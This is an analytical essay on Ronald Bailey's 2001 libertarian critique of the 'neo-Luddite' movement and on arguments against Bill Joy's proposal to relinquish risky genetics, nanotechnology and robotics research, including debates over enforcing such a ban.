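# Ronald Bailey's "Rage Against the Machines" and the libertarian case against Bill Joy's call for relinquishment

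## What did Bill Joy propose, and how did his proposal come to Bailey's attention?

*Rage Against the Machines* (2001) is an essay by Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the American libertarian magazine Reason. Bailey reports on a weekend conference in New York and attacks its speakers as a "neo-Luddite movement" that wants to halt both new technology and free trade. Near the end he mentions that many of them had endorsed a proposal by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In the April 2000 issue of the technology magazine Wired, Joy had argued that some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could lead to human extinction and that humanity should give it up. He called this relinquishment. Bailey covers the idea in a single sentence, so a reader needs Joy's own version first.

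### The danger Joy saw

Joy had spent some twenty-five years building software and computers. At Berkeley in the 1970s he began what became the university's widely used version of the Unix operating system. He then joined the founders of Sun, helped design three families of microprocessors and worked on the programming language Java. Joy (2000) describes this career at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*, partly to establish that he is "not a Luddite".

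Joy dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil expected people to become robots or merge with them, and gave Joy part of a forthcoming book. One passage is about what might happen once machines do everything better than people. People might hand over more and more decisions until they depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide, or a small elite might keep control and no longer need the rest of humanity. The passage turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions criminally insane, but he "saw some merit in the reasoning". In October 1999 he presented his own version of the worry in a brief talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which he expanded for Wired.

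Joy called the three fields GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology (manipulating matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included machines more intelligent than people. His argument starts from self-replication. "A bomb is blown up only once", he writes, but an engineered organism or a tiny robot can copy itself, so one release may spread with no further human help. Joy had worked for decades on computer networks, where runaway copying was a nuisance that could at worst take down a network, and he expected it to do far more damage in the physical world.

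Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programs tended to need large operations. Joy thought GNR technologies would need neither rare materials nor large plants. Someone with the right knowledge could use them, and knowledge is easy to copy. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and expected it to put extreme power in the hands of individuals and small groups. The Christian Science Monitor's *Our changing face* (2000) reports that, at a conference in Maine that autumn, he compared it to giving every passenger on a plane a button that could crash it.

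In genetics, Joy worried about an artificial plague, released on purpose or by accident. In nanotechnology, he took up the "gray goo" scenario from Eric Drexler, the field's best-known popularizer, in which tiny self-copying machines outcompete living things and consume the biosphere. His fear about robotics requires neither an accident nor a malicious person. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who reasoned that in a completely free market, robot-run industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Moravec thought that government coercion, especially taxes, could hold this off, perhaps for a long time. This passage is awkward for a libertarian, but it describes a different problem from a lone terrorist with a laboratory, and a policy that stops one might do nothing about the other.

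Joy expected intelligent robots to be possible by 2030 and the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that build things one molecule at a time, within about twenty years. Both dates depended on a recent change of mind. Until 1999 he had expected progress in computer chips to run into physical limits around 2010. Then a physicist friend told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical, and he extended the trend by another thirty years. He gave no estimate of his own for the risk of extinction, but cited the philosopher John Leslie's figure of at least 30 percent and Kurzweil's remark that humanity had a better than even chance of coming through. His argument depends mainly on the danger of combining technologies that copy themselves with easily obtained knowledge, so a reader can take it seriously while doubting every date.

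### Relinquishment

Joy thought the only realistic option was to hold back any technology that posed too great a danger, which meant setting limits on the search for "certain kinds of knowledge". He reached this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Some people had proposed leaving Earth, but he asked who would be responsible for those left behind, and suspected that the danger would follow the colonists. Drexler had proposed an active nanotechnological shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that such a shield could malfunction and attack the biosphere, and that defenses against the other two technologies would be about as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

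That is a stronger demand than regulating products, because it also covers research. It also differs from a moratorium, which is temporary. But its scope is narrower than its reputation suggests. When Joy discusses enforcement, he writes of "certain GNR technologies", and he thinks golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, is probably a good thing if its developers take care. He never lists the technologies he wants relinquished. He says humanity would first have to agree on where it was heading, and could then work out what to relinquish. Without a list, it is hard to judge what would be lost under a ban, and Joy's critics could assume the broadest reading.

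Joy was more specific about enforcement, which would require inspections and monitoring to verify that everyone was keeping to the ban. He wanted a verification regime similar to the one for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", covering cyberspace as well as physical sites. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle on violations even if they would suffer greatly for it. He admitted that these measures would reduce privacy, trade secrecy and freedom of action, and that people would resist them. He hoped new intellectual property protections would make the openness bearable for companies.

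Joy cites nuclear weapons as a warning and biological weapons as grounds for hope. The Manhattan Project's physicists kept working on the bomb after Germany's defeat had removed their original reason for building it. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan grew out of a proposal to hand nuclear weapons work over to an international agency, but the UN never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the arms race followed. Joy calls the American decision to stop developing biological weapons, made unilaterally and without preconditions, "a shining example of relinquishment". The reasoning was that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but little to copy, so rogue states or terrorists would end up with them too. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and a chemical weapons convention in 1993.

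The logic of the biological case carries over to GNR, since there too the first inventor has to develop the technology and everyone else can copy it. The politics carries over less well, as Joy partly concedes. Governments ran the old weapons programs and could close their own laboratories, but companies were developing GNR technologies for profit, and the same work could lead to a cure or a weapon. By Joy's own rule, verification gets harder as forbidden work gets harder to tell from legitimate work, so inspectors would have the most trouble in the fields he feared most.

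### Bailey and Reason

Few magazines were less likely to sympathize with Joy than Reason. Virginia Postrel, its editor through the 1990s, had set out much of its outlook in her 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which divides people by their attitude to change into "dynamists" and "stasists." Dynamists welcome an open-ended future that emerges from decentralized trial and error, with a few general rules and no overall plan. Stasists want stability or control. They include reactionaries, who would restore a real or imagined past, and technocrats, who accept only planned change. Postrel draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, so no central authority can gather enough of it to plan well.

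Postrel's process of trial and error works when people survive their errors and learn from them, but Joy claimed that with self-replicating machines "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents". If he was right, that process could not correct such accidents in its usual way. If he was wrong, he was asking for worldwide control of research to prevent something that would never happen. Postrel answered him within two months in *Joy, to the World* (2000), which Reason ran in June under the subtitle "A techno-celebrity's childish manifesto".

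Bailey studied philosophy and economics and, according to Reason, wrote for Forbes from 1987 to 1990. He joined Reason as science correspondent in 1997 and later described himself as a libertarian transhumanist, someone who wants people to be free to enhance their bodies and minds with technology. Much of his earlier work attacked forecasts of environmental catastrophe, but he did not oppose every ban. In his 1993 book *Eco-Scam*, he accepted phasing out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. He later explained that an international treaty was the appropriate response because property rights in the atmosphere are so hard to assign.

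### From an advertisement to the Teach-In

Joy had hoped for a wide discussion among people with no prior bias for or against technology, but some of the first to take up his warning had campaigned against new technologies for years. In 2000 the Turning Point Project, a coalition of nonprofit groups, bought a series of advertisements in the New York Times. Salon's *Techno-dystopia* (2000) reported that the coalition had about 80 groups and that the year's campaign cost $1 million. Five of the advertisements dealt with "technomania" and criticized targets ranging from computers in schools to online shopping.

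The one on "techno-utopianism" cited Joy. Bruns found its three paragraphs on nanotechnology reasonably accurate in *Alarms about Techno-Utopianism*, a notice for the Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology organization. The coalition presented Joy as one of the few major scientists openly critical of the field, and cited his fears about escaped self-replicating machines and military uses. It called relinquishment a good start but went much further, demanding "referenda on every technological development beyond a certain scale". The coalition thus judged technologies by their size, while Joy judged them by whether they could cause a catastrophe that nobody could stop.

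Bailey replied in Reason with *Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again*, published on 29 August 2000 or very shortly before. *LUDDITES*, Bradbury's (2000) post to a mailing list of technological enthusiasts, names Bailey as the author and gives a web address with that date in its file name. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was discussing the article on 29 August. So Bailey had met relinquishment, as a slogan in an activist advertisement, by the end of that summer. He very probably knew of it sooner, since Reason had published Postrel's reply in June.

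Jerry Mander, who wrote much of the advertising copy, was also president of the International Forum on Globalization, a group critical of free trade and corporate power. He told Salon that "technology should be assumed guilty until proven innocent". In February 2001 his group held a Teach-In on Technology and Globalization at Hunter College in New York, and Bailey was among the reported 1,400 people who attended. His online dispatch, *Rebels Against the Future*, appeared on 28 February. Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group, forwarded it the same day in *ENTROPIAN ALERT!* (2001) and mentioned that he had talked to Bailey about speaking at the institute's next conference.

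Bailey opens the dispatch with a prediction by Francis Collins, head of the Human Genome Project, that major anti-technology movements would be active by 2030. Bailey writes that Collins was three decades late. He calls several of the speakers "self-declared luddites", and Mander did use the word for his allies. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. According to Books & Culture, the psychologist Chellis Glendinning revived the name in a 1990 manifesto, and "neo-Luddite" has since meant a modern opponent of new technology. Some accept the name and others hear it as an insult. Roszak, in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, defends those who accept it and objects that there has "never been a movement that called all technology evil". Joy had already refused the name. Mander and two other speakers, Jeremy Rifkin and Kirkpatrick Sale, were much closer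 to what Reason's readers would expect, and Postrel had used Rifkin and Sale as examples of reactionaries in 1998.

The speakers' demands varied. Rifkin, a longtime critic of biotechnology, wanted a strict global moratorium on releasing genetically modified organisms and an end to gene patents. Rich Hayes, who ran a group concerned with human genetics, wanted global bans on reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic changes, but only regulation of other human genetic technologies. He also named Reason, Bailey's magazine, as a leader of the movement he feared. Stephanie Mills, an environmental activist, called for society to adopt the precautionary principle.

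Under weaker forms of this principle, a possible serious harm can justify restricting a technology before anyone has proved the harm. Bailey defines it in a very strong form, under which nobody may use a new technology until someone has shown that it has no negative impact. He had some grounds for this. Mills wanted new technologies "presumed guilty until proven innocent", nearly the same phrase Mander used to Salon. Martin Teitel, who directed a group opposed to biotechnology, was asked how a scientist could prove a crop safe without the field trials that the principle would forbid. He answered that it was politically safer for him to ask for safety than to say he wanted the science shut down, and that under such a rule biotechnologists "don't get to do it period". Bailey took this as an admission of bad faith, and it is hard to read Teitel's answer otherwise. But it is weak evidence about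 Hayes, who named the things he wanted banned and left the rest to regulators.

The dispatch doesn't mention Joy, and none of the speakers Bailey quotes in it talks about self-replication, new weapons or human extinction. They complained mostly about corporate power. When Pat Mooney, a Canadian critic of biotechnology, described assemblers that could make anything out of sewage or air, Bailey found the prospect attractive. Bailey first mentioned Joy when he expanded the piece for the July 2001 issue, where he wrote that many speakers had endorsed Joy's call to relinquish biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics "as simply too dangerous to use". This wording extends Joy's proposal from "certain" technologies to all of them.

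Reason ran the expanded essay as its cover story, "Attack of the Neo-Luddites", which The American Prospect called smart. Bailey followed it on 4 July with *Nanotech Negativism*. The Foresight Institute noted at the time that this essay addressed a report from Mooney's organization and dealt directly with gray goo. Bailey returned to the dispute in 2003, in a review of the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Neither the dispatch nor the July essay mentions McKibben.

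## What does "Rage Against the Machines" argue, and how well?

Bailey's July essay is about a movement. He treats the Teach-In's speakers as its intellectual architects and answers them theme by theme. He focuses mostly on Jerry Mander, Kirkpatrick Sale and the Indian activist Vandana Shiva, but also criticizes Stephanie Mills and Jeremy Rifkin. He gives Joy only one sentence, so the essay applies to relinquishment only to the extent that its general defense of technology also covers the particular dangers Joy described.

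Bailey writes in Reason that the neo-Luddites want to halt globalization in two steps. They would slow or stop all new technologies, mainly through the precautionary principle, and then block freer trade. They would replace the world economy with "mandatory, small-scale, economically self-sufficient autarkies" modeled on traditional cultures. Hardly any of the people he quotes fit this whole description, though some fit parts of it.

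### Cars and choice

Many speakers at the Teach-In said that technology is not neutral. Bailey agrees, and wonders who ever said it was. He cares more about how people come to adopt a technology and whose interests it serves. In his view, adoption is decentralized and people keep revising their choices, so lasting technologies generally benefit many people.

Cars are Bailey's main example. Sale had told an interviewer that the automobile was "intended to increase consumerism, individualism, anomie, community disintegration" and the power of markets. Bailey replies that Henry Ford wanted to make money by selling cheap, convenient transport. The world had a few thousand automobiles in 1900, 70 million vehicles in 1950 and over 500 million in 2000, which Bailey takes as proof that people everywhere find cars emancipating, or at least worth owning. He admits that cars pollute, but points out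 that horses and mules needed tens of millions of acres of pasture and left city streets full of manure, and that railroads once took nearly a quarter of all the wood used in America.

This answers Sale pretty well but is weaker against Mander, who had written that anyone who accepts cars also accepts roads, oil and the huge institutions that supply the oil. Mander told London (2001), in *Megatechnology*, that computers are now so entangled with other technologies that nobody can relate to them "on a one-to-one basis". Bailey concedes that any technology implies many others, but says the same is true of the simpler tools his opponents prefer. That's true, but his argument relies on individual choice, and someone who chooses not to buy a car may still have to live beside the highway.

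Leaded gasoline is a harder case for Bailey. In *Libertarians are Right!*, an otherwise admiring response to his essay, the journalist Chris Mooney (2001) mentions a 1985 Environmental Protection Agency finding that heart disease caused by lead had killed an average of 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out. Drivers had bought the fuel willingly for decades, and everyone who breathed the exhaust shared the harm. Regulators got rid of it, which consumers might never have done.

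A defender of Bailey could say that people noticed the mistake and fixed it, as trial and error requires. That reply fails against Joy, because someone who releases an engineered plague doesn't need customers and can harm people who never adopted the technology. Once the organism is copying itself, no agency can phase it out over ten years. The number of satisfied car owners is evidence about what cars do for their owners, but it is almost no evidence about a danger of this kind.

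### Precaution as a disguised ban

Bailey next attacks the precautionary principle. He says it would make every new technology wait for regulators, who would apply subjective criteria such as whether anyone "needed" the technology or whether it was "too socially disruptive". His best evidence is Martin Teitel's admission that he asked for safety because that was politically safer than asking to shut the science down.

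Bailey appears to be the only source for that remark. He concludes from it that neo-Luddites in general invoke the principle to rig the outcome in their favor, but one activist's candid remark isn't enough to show that.

The rule is a trap, whatever anyone intended, because it forbids the trials it requires. Bradley Doucet, a reader writing in Reason's *Letters* (2001), thought Bailey had been too gentle. He pointed out that "x is completely safe" is a universal statement, so tests can refute it but never prove it. A rule that requires such proof would forbid every technology, with or without field trials.

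Weaker versions of the principle escape this objection. The Council for Agricultural Science and Technology makes roughly that distinction in *Impact of the Precautionary Principle on Feeding Current and Future Generations* (2018). It credits the principle with drawing attention to risk management, and expects only the stricter versions to suppress innovation and damage health and the economy.

None of this applies to Joy. The charge against Teitel is that he hid a ban inside a safety rule, but Joy openly asked people to give up certain research and listed some of the drawbacks. To answer Joy, Bailey would have to show that an open ban is wrong even for the most dangerous technologies.

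### Progress and the past

Bailey bases his positive case for markets and technology largely on a few numbers. Average life expectancy worldwide was 30 years in 1900 and 66 a century later. Infant mortality was falling even in Bangladesh and Kenya. No country had universal suffrage at the start of the twentieth century, and 120 of 192 had it by the end. Bailey grants that the connections are complicated, but he sees no way other than "democratic, technological capitalism" to lift hundreds of millions of people out of poverty.

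The life expectancy figures hold up well. Later historical estimates put the world average at about 32 in 1900 and 66 or 67 in 2000. It is harder to say how much of the increase is due to markets. Bailey lists sanitation among the benefits of market-based societies, but governments built many of the sewers and ran many of the vaccination campaigns.

Bailey then turns to the societies his opponents admired. Mander had described native peoples who worked very little, flirted and played a lot of music. Bailey accepts that finding food could be easy in good times, but argues that a drought or an attack by neighbors could immediately bring starvation and death. He puts life expectancy at birth at 26 years for hunter-gatherers and 19 for early farmers.

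The figure of 26 is reasonable but misleading on its own. In a 2007 comparison of recent small-scale societies, the anthropologists Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan found life expectancies at birth between 21 and 37 years. Childhood deaths pull that average down. Only about 57 percent of hunter-gatherer children reached 15, but adults most often died at around 70. Bailey is right about the terrible loss of children, but the figure doesn't mean that nobody lived past thirty.

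His claim that the Aztecs sacrificed more than 50,000 people a year is much shakier. Bailey states it as fact, but it is a guess, because nobody has a reliable count. In 1946 the physiologist and historian Sherburne Cook estimated about 15,000 a year for central Mexico, and the historian Woodrow Borah later suggested 250,000. Archaeologists have since dug up more than 600 skulls from the great skull rack in Mexico City, which confirm that the killing was extensive but don't establish an annual rate.

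The choice of example is a bigger problem than the exact number. The Aztecs, Maya and Incas had cities, armies and ruling classes, while Mills was praising hunter-gatherer bands, and we can learn little about such bands from evidence about empires. Bailey does better with female circumcision in Africa and India's caste system, since both are living traditions that an admirer of traditional cultures would have to either defend or disown. His example of New Zealand's giant moas, which people hunted to extinction, also works well because it is hard to reconcile with Mills's picture of people "embedded in healthy ecosystems".

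Joy could accept nearly all of this. He had no wish to live as a forager, and his fears were about the next few decades. A century of longer lives shows that people survived that century's technologies, but it's weak evidence about a technology whose first serious accident might kill everyone, because no one would be left to record it.

### Sale's bioregions

The most extreme localism Bailey found was bioregionalism, which he calls "ecological feudalism". A bioregion is an area, such as a watershed or valley, with natural boundaries and its own climate, soils, wildlife and human cultures. Sale wanted people to organize their economies and governments around these areas. Bailey says each one would have to be completely self-sufficient, "with no inter-regional trade allowed".

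Bailey quotes *Mother of All*, a 1983 lecture by Sale published by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics. Sale did say in it that a bioregion would find everything it needed, including luxuries, within its own environment. But he didn't say that trade would be prohibited, and he rejected creating bioregions by "legislative or administrative fiat". He thought that people would resist and sabotage a bioregional future if anyone tried to dictate it, so it could come only by slow evolution.

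Sale's later statements are not entirely consistent. In an interview with Turner (2007), in *Apostle of Catastrophe*, he looked forward to "sustainable production and trade", and shortly afterwards to the use of "resources only from the bioregion". Bailey could fairly say that Sale's ideal left little room for trade. But Bailey's words "allowed" and "mandatory" imply coercion, which Sale had disowned in the lecture Bailey was quoting.

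Bailey also asks what the people of the Pacific Northwest would eat, since wheat, apples and potatoes originated elsewhere. This misreads Sale, who wanted food based on what a region could grow, "particularly" in its native state. In the same lecture, Sale names potatoes, an Andean crop, among the things that distinguish the part of the Connecticut valley where he was speaking.

Writers closer to bioregionalism have raised stronger objections than Bailey's joke about salmon and berries, because theirs hold even on a generous reading of Sale. Cato's sympathetic paper *Home Economics* (2019) quotes a 1990 complaint by a writer named Barry that strict self-sufficiency condemns people in resource-poor regions to their fate. Later bioregionalists answered this complaint by permitting trade in goods that a region's climate can't supply. Cato also describes Sale's confidence that every region could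 feed, clothe and heat its people as largely "an article of faith".

Bailey's argument about tyranny is stronger. He accurately quotes Sale's prediction that free bioregions would include aristocracies, oligarchies and theocracies as well as democracies. Sale warned his audience that this might be painful to hear, but argued that people in a small place can see wrongdoing and its consequences, and that the damage stays within narrow regional limits. That defense offers little to people born in a theocracy. It also doesn't address Joy's concern, since a self-replicating organism would spread beyond regional boundaries.

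### The commons, and Rifkin's genes

Bailey then argues that private property protects nature. Fisheries, tropical forests and rivers often belong to nobody, so everyone has a reason to take as much as possible before someone else does. He would divide such resources and assign rights to them, as New Zealand and Iceland had done with fisheries. He also cites the American market in permits to emit sulfur dioxide. Between 1995 and 1999, emissions fell some 22 percent below federal targets, at a cost more than 40 percent below initial projections.

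This is standard economics for resources that anyone may use without limit. But Bailey extends it to all commons, and says that managing a commons politically takes a central authority and bureaucrats. Many communities have managed theirs with local rules. Cato describes an old English rule that let villagers graze in summer only as many cattle as they could feed through the winter. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for studying such arrangements.

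Later research has also weakened his example of a ruined commons, the Sahel south of the Sahara. Bailey blamed herders who shared their pasture. Climate researchers have since traced the great droughts of the 1970s and 1980s mainly to changes in ocean temperatures, and much of the region turned greener once rain returned. Sulfur dioxide is a better example, but an awkward one for a libertarian, because a federal limit on emissions gave the permits their value.

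Rifkin called the gene pool "a shared commons" that should be held in trust for all humanity. His proposed ban on patents would have covered genes, cells, tissues, organs and whole organisms. He also wanted the moratorium on releasing modified organisms and a global tax on human gene therapies and biotech drugs, with the proceeds going to developing countries.

Bailey's argument about overgrazing doesn't apply to genes, because studying a gene doesn't use it up. Patents need a different defense, usually that companies won't pay for research that competitors can copy, and Bailey doesn't give one in this essay. The tax could raise money only if companies kept selling gene therapies and biotech drugs, so Rifkin evidently expected a good deal of biotechnology to continue. Bailey overlooks this, and it fits poorly with his claim that the movement wanted to stop biotechnology.

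Instead Bailey brings up Rifkin's record. In 1979 Rifkin predicted an age of scarcity in which the world would run out of resources such as oil and timber, and in 1995 he predicted that new technology would soon cause massive unemployment. Neither had happened by 2001. Bailey says that Rifkin was right "for once" when he called the fight over biotechnology the century's big wrestling match. The failed forecasts are a good reason to doubt Rifkin's next one, but they don't help decide who should own a gene. Bailey returned to the unemployment question in *Were the Luddites Right After All?*, after the Great Recession. American joblessness was then around 8 percent, and he was again skeptical.

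Bailey gives Joy a single sentence, between the passages on trade and on Rifkin. He cites Joy's call for relinquishment as an example of what the movement wants, but does not rebut it. He never mentions self-replication, so someone who read only this essay would not learn why Joy thought the technologies were too dangerous.

Earlier in the essay, Bailey says that his opponents' plans require governments "with far more sweeping powers than current ones possess", which does apply to Joy. The remark is unfair to Sale, who told Turner that he had always opposed governments, but it's reasonable about Rifkin's global tax, and even more so about worldwide inspections of laboratories. However, Bailey makes it in a discussion of corporate lobbying and doesn't connect it to Joy.

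### Readers, and the word "Luddite"

Bailey almost immediately found an admirer on the left in Mooney (not Pat Mooney of the Teach-In), who was writing for the liberal magazine The American Prospect. Mooney thought that liberals should side with libertarians on genetically modified food and that distrust of technology was "fundamentally reactionary", though he noticed "an element of hyperbole" in Bailey's announcement that a global movement had just been born. The Foresight Institute was less enthusiastic, although it had reason to welcome an attack on opponents of nanotechnology. Its notice, *Reason correspondent rages against "neo-Luddite movement"*, called Bailey's earlier pieces on the subject "diatribes".

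Reason printed three letters about the essay in November, none from anyone Bailey had attacked. One was Doucet's. Another, from T. A. Heppenheimer, likened the neo-Luddites to the Khmer Rouge. In the third, Dave Gross of San Francisco called the article "rotten", complained of "grizzled hippie" stereotypes and of assertion in place of evidence, and said that radical critics of technology deserved "hard-hitting but thoughtful criticism". Gross has a point about the tone, since Bailey calls Mander humorless and Rifkin a fanatic, and dwells on the audience's age. His complaint about evidence is only partly fair, because Bailey quotes his opponents generously and often gives figures.

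Others had objected to the label "Luddite" well before Bailey used it. MIT Technology Review's *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (1997) argues that the label marks skeptics as romantic and negative, and so keeps them out of policy debates. Its example is a panel on computers in schools, which an advisory council to President Clinton had filled almost entirely with enthusiasts, without inviting the prominent critics Neil Postman and Larry Cuban. This shows that the panel was one-sided, but not that the word "Luddite" was the cause. The column also says that people such as Mander, Mills and Sale don't oppose technology as such but argue about which technologies are good.

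Bailey could reply that his targets chose the word "Luddite" themselves. Mander opened the Teach-In by calling its critics of technology "Luddites, if you will". Sale had accepted the name "Neo-Luddite" in *Ron Chepesiuk*, a 1996 interview in The Sun Magazine. *The Luddites are Back* (Bauerlein, 1996) recounts that he had taken a sledgehammer to a computer on stage a year earlier, so he has little ground to object when a journalist calls him a machine breaker.

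Still, Sale and Bailey meant different things by the word. Sale told the interviewer that a neo-Luddite assesses the effects of a technology and resists it "where appropriate". For most readers the word is simply an insult, and Park (2007), in *Against Technology*, calls it "a term of derision". Historians also disagree about the original Luddites, according to a 2003 review in American Scientist. Some think the Luddites hated the machines, while others think they broke them to put pressure on mill owners at a time when strikes were illegal.

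The reply also works only against people who called themselves neo-Luddites. Rich Hayes wanted to ban two uses of human genetics and regulate the rest, and Joy had said in print that he was no Luddite, but Bailey put both men's proposals on the neo-Luddite agenda anyway. In Joy's case this did real harm to the argument, because readers who saw relinquishment only as an item on that agenda had little reason to find out what he feared.

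## Why did Bailey and his allies say that relinquishment would fail and do harm?

Bailey never published a full answer to Joy, but others who shared his outlook did, several of them within months of Joy's article. They supply most of the argument that his July essay lacks. They thought nobody could enforce a ban and that trying would leave law-abiding people defenseless against whoever broke it, while Bailey himself wrote more about freedom.

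### Policing a ban

Virginia Postrel thought Joy had no idea how many people he would have to watch. She wrote in Reason that his verification regime would need constant surveillance of every garage, basement and bathroom on a planet of six billion potential developers. American police could not even find a suspected clinic bomber in the hills of North Carolina. People would also have strong reasons to cheat. Governments would want the weapons, China and India would want the cheap goods that nanotechnology might make possible, and some rich people would always pay for biotechnology that might save them or someone they loved.

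Joy's own essay contains a partial reply to Postrel. Joy (2000) wanted to act before the dangerous ideas got out, because "once they are out, they are out". Before then, inspectors would mostly have to watch advanced laboratories, not bathrooms. Postrel was describing a ban imposed after the ideas had spread.

Glenn Reynolds, a law professor on the board of the Foresight Institute, thought that even an early ban would fail. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, Reynolds (2003) pointed out that researchers worked with computers and scanning microscopes, which were cheap and often homemade. Inspectors would find no enrichment plant or unusual chemicals, and telltale equipment would appear only once the technology was well advanced, when a ban would no longer be credible. He also doubted that anyone could define the forbidden work. A ban on assemblers alone would permit nearly all the research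 leading up to them and push only the last steps underground. A broader ban would cover chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology, and officials would have to approve any project close to the forbidden work.

The problem of definition is the more damaging one, since Joy never said which technologies he meant. It is less certain that researchers could hide forbidden work. A laboratory with a homemade microscope is nowhere near able to build an assembler, and a project that became able to would probably have to grow large enough for somebody to notice it.

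Reynolds also recounts that Eric Drexler once tried relinquishment on his own, by keeping quiet when he first saw what nanotechnology might do. He gave up after realizing that others could have the same idea, and later found that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated him by decades. His silence achieved nothing, which is a problem for Joy, who relied partly on a code of conduct among scientists.

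### Does a ban have to be perfect?

Reynolds's biggest objection was that a ban "must be both universal and perfect to be any good". If it stopped 99.999 percent of nanotechnology research but missed a few projects in rogue states, he expected it to do about as much harm as the research would have done, without the benefits. The harm might even be greater, because those states would then have a monopoly on a powerful technology.

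A ban can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe even if it doesn't stop everyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people or groups are capable of causing a catastrophe, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one of them does it this year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5 percent. If a ban stops all but 1,000 of them, and those who remain are no more dangerous than the rest, the yearly risk falls to 0.1 percent. The expected frequency falls from about one catastrophe a decade to about one in a thousand years.

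If the remaining 1,000 are each a hundred times as dangerous, however, the risk is 9.5 percent again and the ban has achieved nothing.

Whether Reynolds is right depends on why the people who ignore the ban are more dangerous. He is right if the ban made them so, by driving careful researchers into secret laboratories or by preventing anyone from building defenses. But if they were always the reckless ones, they were there before the ban too. The original risk was then about 18 percent, not 9.5, and the ban has cut it roughly in half. The existence of people who ignore treaties is therefore not enough to make a ban useless. Joy's critics need the stronger claim that a ban makes such people more dangerous than they would otherwise have been.

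With the same numbers, Reynolds's 99.999 percent ban would leave one actor out of 100,000. The risk would be as high as before only if that actor had a 9.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A hostile state with a monopoly on a decisive weapon might be that dangerous, but Reynolds would have to show that it is.

Accidents are a better argument for an imperfect ban, because careful, law-abiding people cause them too. Joy told Walker in an interview that disaster could follow from good or bad intentions and could start as an accident. By February 2001 he had an example, which Scheinin (2001) reported in *Guiding Science*. Australian scientists trying to engineer a contraceptive vaccine for mice had accidentally created a disease that killed the mice. Those scientists would presumably have obeyed a ban.

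The nanotechnology theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle conclude in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that nobody would build gray goo by accident. They quote an analysis which found that a machine would have to combine five difficult capabilities to consume the biosphere, including moving through the environment and breaking down random chemicals for raw material. If they are right, the danger comes mainly from people who would build such a machine on purpose, and those people are the least likely to comply with relinquishment.

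### Who builds the defenses?

Most of the critics' arguments that a ban would make things worse concern defense. Freitas and Merkle argue that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups who might otherwise develop countermeasures. Reynolds had made a similar point in 2000, in a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*. Dangerous uses may have the advantage while a technology is young, and protective uses may catch up as it matures. Limits that slow all development would then lengthen the "window of vulnerability".

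His historical example is weak. Freitas and Merkle quote him on a British act of 1875 that barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. He says that, as a result, German missiles later fell on London rather than British missiles on Germany. The act did hinder British amateurs in the 1930s. But the V-2 was a state-funded German army project, and a law about private experiments did not stop the British government from funding a similar project.

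Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, cited a more recent precedent, computer viruses. They copy themselves, and people had feared that they would destroy the networks they infected, but a sort of immune system of protective software grew up in response. He estimated the damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers. Kurzweil admitted that computer viruses don't usually kill anyone, and expected people to respond far more intensely to something that did. That is probably true, but programmers usually write the remedy after a virus has infected the first machines. The owners can wipe those machines and start again, but nobody can revive the first people killed by a plague.

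Freitas concluded in 2000 that countermeasures against self-replicating machines were feasible. Joy responded that any such shield looked "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. He had already compared Drexler's shield to the Reagan administration's planned defense against nuclear missiles, and quoted Arthur C. Clarke's view that even local systems would let a few percent of missiles through.

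So Joy rejected defenses partly because they would not stop every attempt, and Reynolds rejected bans for the same reason. But an imperfect measure can still greatly reduce the risk. In the example above, a defense that stopped nine attempts out of ten would cut the yearly risk from 9.5 percent to about 1 percent, and a country could combine it with a ban. Joy's fear that a shield might run amok is harder to dismiss, but it applies to swarms of machines patrolling the biosphere and hardly at all to vaccines.

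By late 2003 Joy was talking about giving "the good guys a head start", which Freitas and Merkle present as an admission. It may have been one, but holding everyone else back would also give the good guys a head start.

### Biopreparat

Joy's most hopeful precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons. Reynolds and Dave Kopel, of the free-market Independence Institute, used the same precedent to argue against him in *Wait a Nano-Second…* (2000), relying on Ed Regis's history of germ warfare, *The Biology of Doom*. By their account, the two superpowers had kept roughly level and given these weapons a low priority until the 1972 convention banned them. The Soviets, expecting the Americans to comply, then saw a chance to gain a decisive advantage. They created Biopreparat, expanded their stocks of anthrax and tularemia, and accumulated huge quantities of smallpox bred to be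 especially deadly. Reynolds and Kopel concluded that outlawing nanotechnology would likewise give outlaws another reason to develop it.

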